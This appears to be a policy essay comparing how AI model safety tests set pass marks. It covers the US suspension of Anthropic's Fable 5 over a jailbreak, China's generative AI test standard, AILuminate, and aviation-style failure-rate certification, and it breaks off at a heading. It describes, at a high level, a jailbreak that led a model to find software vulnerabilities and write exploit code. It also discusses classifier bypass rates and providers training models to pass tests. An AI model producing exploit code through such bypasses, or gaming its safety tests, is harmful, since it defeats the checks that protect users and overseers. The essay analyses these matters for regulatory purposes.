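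Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department was therefore able to take a model off the market without consulting other agencies, which the executive order requires the NSA to do before it labels one.

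The stated concern was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor. It reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word for much of this, and the company wanted to resume selling the model.

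If Anthropic's account is accurate, whether Fable 5 failed depends on the definition of failure. It failed if any bypass of the guardrail counts, but passed if a bypass counts only when it gives attackers something they couldn't get from another public model. No public document from before the release had settled which definition applied.

Neither definition is obviously right. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is plausible, since AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its December 2025 report, although no tester had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. But comparing a model with its rivals loosens the standard whenever a rival releases something dangerous. A company could defend almost any leak by pointing to a competitor's model that leaks the same information.

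### What changed before the model returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The company admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The 99% figure is the closest thing to a public test result in this case, and it is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials, and even a 1% failure rate could give a persistent attacker a good chance of getting through. The company adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure also covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier handles others.

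According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the guardrails from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about Fable 5 but makes the suspension harder to explain. If CAISI thought the original guardrails were that strong, its opinion can't have been the reason for the order, and it isn't clear what the new classifier had to achieve.

The public passages of the government's letters don't give the thresholds either. The 26 June letter referred to "diversion risks", the export-control term for a product reaching people who shouldn't have it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it also mentioned, without explanation, a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major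 Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", but the public passages contain no measure of what made them appropriate.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, says that when Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, he posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" seems at odds with the government's recent disclaimer of any preclearance requirement. The two don't formally conflict, because the disclaimer applies only to its own section of the executive order and leaves other laws alone, but for a developer the effect is much the same as a preclearance requirement. Gold also reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and that OpenAI said such a process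 shouldn't become the long-term default.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, though perhaps high on ease of use. A scale like this would at least have shown where Anthropic and the government disagreed. It still needs a score at which a model must be withdrawn from the market, and the companies drafting it have a commercial interest in setting that score high.

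### Cato's objection

After Fable 5 returned, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "no one knows" what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It calls the arrangement a disguised licensing system, and in some ways worse than an open one. A formal regulator would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, and Congress would define its powers. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over another company's claim, which the public learned about from the press. Cato adds that an administration with this much discretion could punish companies it dislikes. That worry had some basis, since Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk, but no public evidence shows that this dispute caused the suspension.

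Outsiders know which report set off the suspension and one thing that Anthropic changed afterwards. They don't know the rule that connects the two, so another developer can't learn much from the case. For example, a rival that found its own guardrail blocked a similar technique 97% of the time couldn't tell from public information whether to delay its release.

Cato also concludes that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had cooperated. By its own account, it worked before the release with the US government, AISI and private organisations, whose testers spent thousands of hours attacking the guardrails. If anything, the case shows that cooperating doesn't protect a developer when nobody has agreed beforehand what test result is good enough.

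### The case for a secret test

There are two good reasons to keep at least part of a cyber test secret. First, a developer that has the questions can train a model to handle them without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Second, a detailed benchmark could give malicious actors a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. A criminal group could, for example, use an official set of realistic attack tasks to choose among downloadable models.

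These arguments are strongest for the tasks. Learner drivers in Britain don't know the route of their driving test, but they do know that they can make up to 15 minor faults and no serious ones. The NSA could likewise keep its tasks secret and publish the number of tasks, the types of skill they cover, the tools a model may use, and the score that makes it a covered model. An attacker who can't see the tasks would gain little from knowing that the threshold is, say, 60%. The agencies might reply that even a list of skills would reveal which attacks they fear most. That could justify leaving out some details, but it would hardly justify withholding the definition of "state-of-the-art".

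Secrecy about the method matters more for a non-deterministic model. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks out of 100 and a model's true success rate is 48%. The model would still score 50 or higher by chance in about 38% of tests. A developer that knew this could ask for a longer test, but one that receives only the label, or no notice at all, can't tell a clear result from a lucky or unlucky run.

Mistakes in an unpublished test can also go unnoticed by outsiders. Outsiders know about the misconfigured router in AISI's simulated network because AISI published an account of it. Campus Technology notes that confidentiality makes it hard for customers, researchers and smaller developers to judge whether officials apply the rules consistently. A second government laboratory could partly check the tests even if they stayed unpublished, but the White House has made that harder. It asked OpenAI and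 Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model.

The administration has also withheld unclassified material, so security doesn't explain all of the secrecy. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for the framework's unclassified parts, including the terms of participation. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson replied that the parts being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the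 framework only "very partly". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

### How drug approval handles uncertain evidence

Drug regulators also have to make yes-or-no decisions about products whose effects vary. A drug that helps patients on average may do nothing for many of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts statistical evidence, but it expects a company to decide how it will judge the results before seeing them. The protocol for a major trial specifies the number of patients, the statistical analysis and the primary endpoint, which is the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded. For a blood pressure drug, the endpoint might be the average fall in pressure after 12 weeks compared with a placebo.

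Fixing the endpoint in the protocol gives the company one outcome to test, so it can't pick a favorable outcome afterward. If it could test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, it would have a good chance of at least one lucky pass, like a developer who can retake a safety test 20 times.

An agreed endpoint also restrains the regulator. The FDA can still reject a drug because a new danger appears, but it would struggle to reject one because it wishes the trial had measured something else. No such endpoint is known to have existed for Fable 5. Before the release, Anthropic and the government could have agreed that the model would fail if testers with 1,000 hours got it to complete any of ten secret attack tasks that no other public model could complete. The Amazon report might still have worried officials, but both sides could have checked it against a definition written beforehand.

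Cato regards FDA-style approval as deeply flawed and too heavy for AI, but credits the FDA with making technical decisions about specific risks and being somewhat predictable. Cato probably makes drug approval sound more mechanical than it is. Meeting a trial's endpoint shows that a drug works, but officials must still judge whether the benefit justifies the side effects, and there is no general pass mark for that judgment. Trials also miss rare harms, so the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval. Tests of an AI model miss rare harms too, even when they find no problems.

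In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether approval regulation like that used for drugs could work for frontier models. They found several places where it fits poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain. Fable 5 illustrates the first problem. It shares a model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic changed its classifier within three weeks of launch. A regulator would have to decide whether the new classifier made it a new product needing a new trial, a question that doesn't arise for a pill with a fixed formula.

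A drug company can publish its endpoint because nobody can train a pill to do well on it. An AI regulator has to keep some test material secret because developers could train a model on it, and it has to expect new attacks after approval because some users, unlike patients, will look for ways to make the product dangerous. The regulator can still define failure in advance.

### The White House accord of September 2026

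In late September Trump presented a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

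The promise to use an outside auditor is the easiest to test, since a company has either engaged one or it hasn't. The auditor's independence is harder to check without a rule on who pays the auditor and who controls its access to the models. NPR describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and potential conflicts of interest.

An auditor could confirm that a company monitors capabilities by asking for its test records, but the company could satisfy the pledge with a weak test. Monitoring whether a model follows human values is an even vaguer commitment, because two companies could choose different values and tests and both truthfully report that they had kept their promise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to make evaluation results informative outside the specific settings of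 the test.

None of the pledges NPR describes specifies a test result that would stop a release. If an auditor found that a model often ignored its instructions, the company could publish the finding, sell the model anyway and still keep those pledges.

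## Fixed pass marks: China's standard for generative AI services

China has the clearest numerical requirement for AI models. At least 90% of a sample of a model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, set this pass mark in February 2024 in the technical document TC260-003, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A revised version became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The official text is *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), from the market regulator SAMR, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation. Both versions apply to generative AI services offered to the public, so they cover a small company's chatbot as well as frontier models.

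### The risks and the questions

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and health. The last two risks are that an answer is badly wrong or that it is useless, and they matter for services with high safety needs, such as medical advice.

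For the main test, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. A tester then draws at least 1,000 questions at random. People judge the answers to one sample, software such as a keyword filter or a classifier judges another, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample must pass.

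A model that refused every question would do very well on this test, so the standard adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by declining to discuss anything sensitive. Regulators elsewhere could usefully copy this pairing, even if they disagree with the choice of topics.

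The standard also sets pass marks for training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the provider must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, the provider must repeat the check, filter all the data, and then test what remains.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
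| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
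| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

These figures are not compulsory, because the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the sample sizes, the refusal rates and the last two rows of the table are in an appendix headed "for reference". The 2024 document had made the items now in the appendix requirements. It had also told providers to suspend users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, which would have slowed persistent attackers. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose how many such entries lead to suspension. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

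### Who runs the test

China's 2023 interim rules require an assessment and official filing for AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) explains. Providers file through their local cyberspace authority, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says TC260-003 sets a clear standard for the assessment.

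Under the 2024 document, the provider tests its own model or hires an agency to do it. When it files, the provider submits a report with a separate result for each provision. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters must sign the report. The 2025 standard leaves out these procedures, though its introduction still says it supports the filing process.

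A low score does not automatically keep a service off the market. A provider that misses a mark can record "does not conform", then either show that another measure achieves the same effect or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later. The overall conclusion is then that the service partially meets the requirements. Neither document specifies what officials should do with such a report, so the consequence of missing a mark is unclear.

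Officials also test the models themselves. According to a July 2024 *Financial Times* report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, the Cyberspace Administration of China required companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot to take part in a review. Officials put batches of questions to the models, many about politically sensitive matters. A provider that wrote an easy question bank for its self-assessment could still fail this review.

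### What changed in 2026

The number of filed services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 at the end of 2025. By the end of October 2026 there were 1,245, according to ABC Color, and local authorities had registered another 955 applications that rely on an already filed model.

The changes in 2026 mainly affected which services have to file. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that in July seven services that run on the phone itself completed filing, and rules on AI that imitates human interaction took effect. One of the seven was Apple Intelligence, which filed on 8 July, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). A model on a phone can answer questions offline, where its provider can't monitor it, so the 2025 standard requires a security module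 on the device that checks answers, keeps logs and updates its keyword list whenever the phone reconnects.

More rules may follow. In January, TC260 consulted on four draft guides, including one on general principles for the security of AI applications (Han Kun Law Offices, *新法规目录*, 2026). Han Kun's July newsletter reports that China's state planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law.

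### How often a model below the mark passes

The 90% mark applies to the score on a sample, and a sample can be lucky. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are really acceptable. In a random sample of 1,000 independent answers, the expected score is 890, with a standard deviation of

> √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9.

A score of 900 is about one standard deviation above the average, so the model reaches it about 17% of the time. Neither Chinese document limits retakes or requires the provider to report them all. A provider that tests five fresh samples has a 60% chance of at least one pass.

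A small question bank makes the result less random. If a deterministic model gives acceptable answers to 89% of a bank of exactly 2,000 questions, and the tester draws 1,000 of those questions without repeats, the chance of a lucky pass falls to about 9%. The tester could also remove the sampling error by asking the model all 2,000.

A regulator could instead require the 95% lower confidence bound on the true share of acceptable answers to be at least 90%. This bound comes from the binomial distribution, as do the upper bounds on failure rates used for clean test runs. With 1,000 questions, a model would need 916 acceptable answers to pass instead of 900.

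| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of scoring at least 900 | Chance of scoring at least 916 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |
| 93% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

Under the stricter criterion, an 89% model almost never passes, but a 91% model also fails nearly three times out of four. In effect, the provider bears the risk of a wrong result instead of the public, and can reduce that risk by paying for a longer test. With 10,000 questions, the required score would be about 90.5%, and a 91% model would pass about 96% of the time.

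The refusal tests are noisier because they use only 300 questions. A model that refuses 94% of forbidden questions would reach the 95% mark about 28% of the time. Applying the mark to the lower bound would raise the requirement from 285 refusals to 292.

The simple mark may be good enough for China's purposes, because a service with 11% unacceptable answers is hardly worse than one with 10%, and officials can test the model again. The choice of criterion would matter much more if the mark separated a tolerable risk from an intolerable one.

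### Who judges the answers

The standard requires the provider to write the procedures and criteria for recognising the 31 risks. Some, such as pornography, are fairly easy to recognise, but two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an answer harms the national image. If one finds 85 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and the other finds the same 85 plus 30 borderline ones, the model scores 91.5% with the first and 88.5% with the second. The pass mark is fixed, but the score still depends on how reviewers interpret vague terms.

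Software applies its criteria consistently but makes mistakes. If a model gives 88% acceptable answers and a classifier misses a fifth of the unacceptable ones, the measured score is 90.4%. Having people review a sample is a sensible safeguard against this, provided the reviewers are independent of those who need the model to pass.

TC260's September 2025 guideline on reporting incidents also combines numbers with vague language. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, it requires immediate reports of larger incidents, such as serious violations of socialist core values, if they occur five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might have an adverse social impact. The last condition is so broad that officials would rarely need the two numerical ones.

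### What the question bank represents

The test covers 31 kinds of prohibited content, while people mostly ask for help with homework or emails, so a model that fails 10% of the test would probably fail far less often in daily use. The test questions may also be easier to handle than a determined user's prompts, because neither document requires the question bank to include jailbreaks.

The provider's choice of questions can decide the result. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to 1,130, which leaves 870 of the 2,000 questions for the provider to allocate. Suppose a model fails 20% of the questions on socialist core values and 5% of the rest. Its expected score is 92% if the provider writes only the minimum of 400 questions on core values and 85.5% if the provider adds all 870 spare questions to that group, although both question banks satisfy the standard.

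The result also applies only to the model without its filters, because both documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The 90% mark therefore sets no limit on how often the finished product shows users prohibited content.

### Training to the test

The 2025 standard suggests that providers build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, tune the model on it and then test again. This is good engineering practice, but the standard does not require providers to keep the tuning questions out of the 90% test. Suppose a model has trained on half of the test questions, and answers 99% of those acceptably but only 85% of the rest. It would score 92% and pass, although its score on new questions is below the pass mark.

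Preparing for the test has become a business. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes specialised agencies that help companies pass, much as tutors prepare students for a university entrance exam. (The headline mixes up two tests. The 95% refusal rate applies to a separate bank of at least 500 questions, and a model can pass the 2,000-question test by answering acceptably.)

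A model trained on test questions may learn something general from them and handle similar questions better in real use. An examiner can check whether this has happened by comparing the model's scores on familiar and new questions, since a large gap suggests memorisation. The monthly updates could supply new questions, but the standard does not specify how many to replace, and the provider writes the replacements too. The officials' own questions are a better check, as long as companies and their coaches don't obtain them.

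### Political content and catastrophic risk

Much of the Chinese test concerns politics. CSET notes that some of the listed risks, such as bias and the disclosure of personal information, are recognised internationally, but the guidance on questions about China's political system and history is specific to the country's tightly censored internet. According to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), Chinese companies may not let their models give answers that could lead people to question Communist Party rule, though some officials are reluctant to regulate too much.

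The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Instructions for making a weapon might count as content prohibited by law or as a danger to health, but the standard sets no minimum number of questions about them. The 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons, but included no test for this. The 2025 standard dropped the instruction.

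Adding a weapons category to the list would not be enough, because the pass mark is an average over all the risks. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them on weapons, and the model gives dangerous help on all 50. It could still score 97.5%. A separate pass mark for each category would prevent this, but a random sample of 1,000 questions would include only about 25 on weapons. If the model answered all 25 safely, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for weapons questions would still be 11%.

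The pass marks are also too lenient for catastrophic harm. At a 5% failure rate, an attacker making 14 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. That might be acceptable for an offensive joke but not for help with a pathogen. A legislature adapting China's test to frontier risks could keep the general structure but would need far larger samples, stricter pass marks and questions written by experienced attackers.

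### MLCommons' AILuminate

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, handles several of these problems differently. It measures the share of a model's answers that violate a published safety policy with 12 categories of hazard, one of which covers chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, grades a model mostly by comparing this share with that of a reference system made up of relatively safe, small open models.

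| Grade in version 1.0 | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference system gave violating answers 2% of the time, for example, a model would need a rate below 1% for "very good". Comparing models this way avoids having to decide what rate is safe. But every grade except the top one, which has a fixed limit, then depends on which reference models MLCommons chooses, and could fall after an update even if the graded model had not changed.

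MLCommons keeps about 12,000 prompts hidden for official tests and gives developers a separate practice set. Developers therefore cannot memorise the test prompts, although they can still tune a model to the style of the practice prompts. The large number of prompts also keeps sampling error low.

An ensemble of AI models judges the answers, which makes a test of this size affordable and applies the same criteria to every developer. At the top of the scale, however, the ensemble's mistakes can affect the result more than the tested model's. If the ensemble wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200, a model with no violations would receive a violation rate of 0.5%, five times the limit for "excellent".

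AILuminate is closer than the Chinese test to an exam that developers neither write nor mark, but it has no comparable legal role. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU do not require an AILuminate grade for release, and neither do China's rules.

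## A certified failure rate: the aviation model applied to AI

China's standard lets a model fail on a tenth of its test questions. Aviation regulators are far stricter and allow a failure that could destroy an airliner no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Levy and Perl want AI regulators to copy this approach by setting an official limit on failures and testing statistically whether a system stays within it. But aviation regulators don't use such a test for aviation software, because nobody can run one long enough to confirm so low a failure rate.

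### How aviation sets its targets

Aircraft engineers start with a list of things that could go wrong, such as a total loss of flight control. They call each of these a failure condition and classify it by its worst likely effect. The class determines how rare the condition must be and how carefully developers must write any software that could cause it.

| Class | Worst likely effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
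|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system meeting the strictest limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so they did not think the limit unreasonably strict.

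Engineers can meet the limit for hardware by using spares. If two independent computers each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This doesn't work for software, because two computers running the same program have the same bugs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that engineers can't assume that even separately written programs fail independently.

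Developers of aircraft software instead follow DO-178C, a standard for writing and checking that software. At level A they must trace every requirement to the code and to a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Their tests must run every instruction and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Someone who didn't do the work must perform many of the checks. The standard doesn't require anyone to measure the software's failure rate.

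Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. Their source dates from 2011, before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Those crashes don't clearly refute the claim, because the flight-control software did what its requirements specified. The requirements were wrong, and checking the code against them could not reveal the error.

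### Three billion hours

The 3/n rule for clean test runs also works with hours in place of trials. To show with 95% confidence that a system's constant failure rate is at most λ per hour, a tester needs a failure-free run of t hours, where

> t = ln(20)/λ, which is close to 3/λ.

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the test time t is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would still take about 340 years.

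Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but testers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

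Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. Testers tend to find the most frequent bugs first, so later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and only another long run without failures would give much confidence that it hadn't.

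These limits depend on the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach their target in about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

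Language models are easier to test in bulk than flight computers. At one cent each, 3 billion short prompts would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford, but a person or program would have to judge 3 billion answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible, so doubts about the test harness and the method of judging answers now matter more. If an automatic judge never detects some kind of harm, running more prompts won't reveal it.

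Their 2011 article also criticises DO-178B, the earlier version of the aviation standard. They had summed up its position as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting other, insufficient evidence. They acknowledge that some people called this summary a caricature. In their view, careful development is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, which is different from evidence that it fails at a particular rate.

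That distinction makes the aviation model hard to apply to AI. A short program with a precise specification might be free of faults, but the developer of a language model already knows that the model sometimes gives bad answers. The developer also cannot trace each of the model's weights to a requirement. AI regulators therefore have to rely on measured failure rates more than aviation regulators do.

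### Levy and Perl's two stages

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the operational domain, ε. For a camera, the domain might include glare up to a certain brightness. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in return for faster travel. Engineers can't derive either number from the technology alone, so the authority has to set both publicly before the test.

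In the second stage, the developer uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is at or below δ. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test with the same δ and ε, and the developer would have to repeat it after a material update or a change of domain.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the first method for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into fixed categories and give each category a confidence score. For a photo of a cat, it works as follows:

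1. Software makes, say, 1,000 copies of the photo and randomly changes the pixels of each copy by small amounts within a set limit.
2. The network scores every copy, and the software records the highest score for a wrong category, such as 31% for "dog".
3. The Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to extreme values, checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
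4. If they don't, the software applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ is zero. (This λ is a number chosen to make the scores as close to normal as possible, not a failure rate.) It then repeats the test and stops without a result if the scores still aren't normal.
5. From the average and standard deviation, the software calculates how much of the bell curve lies above the score that counts as a failure.

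In one example from Levy and Katz, the average wrong score was 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. They counted a score above 0.6 as a failure. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the estimated failure rate was about 4%.

The method can also estimate the rate of failures that nobody has observed. If the failure score were six standard deviations above the average, a bell curve fitted to only 1,000 trials would give a failure rate of about one in a billion. But a sample of 1,000 seldom includes anything beyond four standard deviations, so this estimate depends on scores still following the bell curve far beyond the observed range.

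Suppose one altered photo in 10,000 triggers a failure, and the scores for all the others follow a bell curve with the failure threshold six standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 photos has a 90% chance of missing all the failures. Its scores could then pass the normality test, and RoMA's estimate of the failure rate would be about 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow weakness and certify an unsafe system. Levy and Katz therefore go too far when they say that the normality test guarantees sound results, because passing it shows only that the sample didn't obviously depart from a bell curve.

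The method also doesn't always produce a result. Levy and Katz tried it with 10,000 test photos on a network that sorts small photos into ten categories. Before the transformation, the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of the photos. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and about 90% in another.

### From one photo to a whole category

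RoMA measures how the network behaves around one input. A regulator needs a figure for all the inputs in a category, such as every photo of a pedestrian. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, run RoMA on a sample of photos, average the results and use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is too high by t or more is at most

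> e^(−2nt²).

The inequality doesn't require a bell curve, but it needs very large samples when t is small. The table compares it with counting failures directly, at 99% confidence.

| Margin or failure rate | Photos needed under Hoeffding's inequality | Trials needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 921 | 90 |
| 1% | About 23,000 | 459 |
| 0.1% | About 2.3 million | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 2.3 × 10^18 | About 4.6 billion |

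Levy and Perl use the last row's target and confidence level as their example. They say that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. Testing 2.3 × 10^18 photos at a million a second would take about 73,000 years, and RoMA would also have to make many altered copies of each photo.

The published gRoMA experiment used 100 photos per category and a margin of five percentage points. Aeroplanes scored best, at 99.91%, and cats and ships scored worst, at 99.52%. With that margin, the failure rate for aeroplanes could be as high as about 5%. Even that bound is doubtful, because for 100 values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the average is at least five points too high. The reported error probability was below 0.16% for every category because the calculation used a much narrower range, five standard deviations either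 side of the average. But Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no value can exceed, and a range estimated from the sample doesn't guarantee this.

gRoMA also tests only photos that the network has already classified correctly. The network in the experiment got 6.3% of ordinary test photos wrong, but these errors didn't lower its score. The score therefore shows how well correct answers survive small changes, which is narrower than the "true failure rate" that Levy and Perl promise to bound.

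### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with the camera of an emergency braking system, using aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide the limit among three conditions, which are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, and weight each by how often drivers encounter it. Electronic noise is always present, so they give it a weight of 1. They put no figures on the other two weights, but a regulator might divide the limit like this:

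| Condition | Share of driving hours | Failures allowed per billion hours in that condition | Share of the total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Glare | 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |

This is useful because it turns one abstract limit into separate engineering tasks. If the camera fails the glare test, for example, the developer knows what to retrain it on.

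However, the limit is per hour, while gRoMA estimates a rate per image. A camera that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 in 100 trillion. A real braking system could combine several images before acting, which would relax that limit by an amount that depends on whether the errors came in clusters. The proposal doesn't deal with this conversion. It also starts only from images in which the network has correctly detected a pedestrian, so it would leave out cases where the network failed to detect one in the first place.

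The case study reports no measurements from a camera or a network. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave testing on a real system to future work. But they also write that it validates the method's statistical properties under realistic industrial conditions, which an example without data can't do.

### The comparison with exact counting

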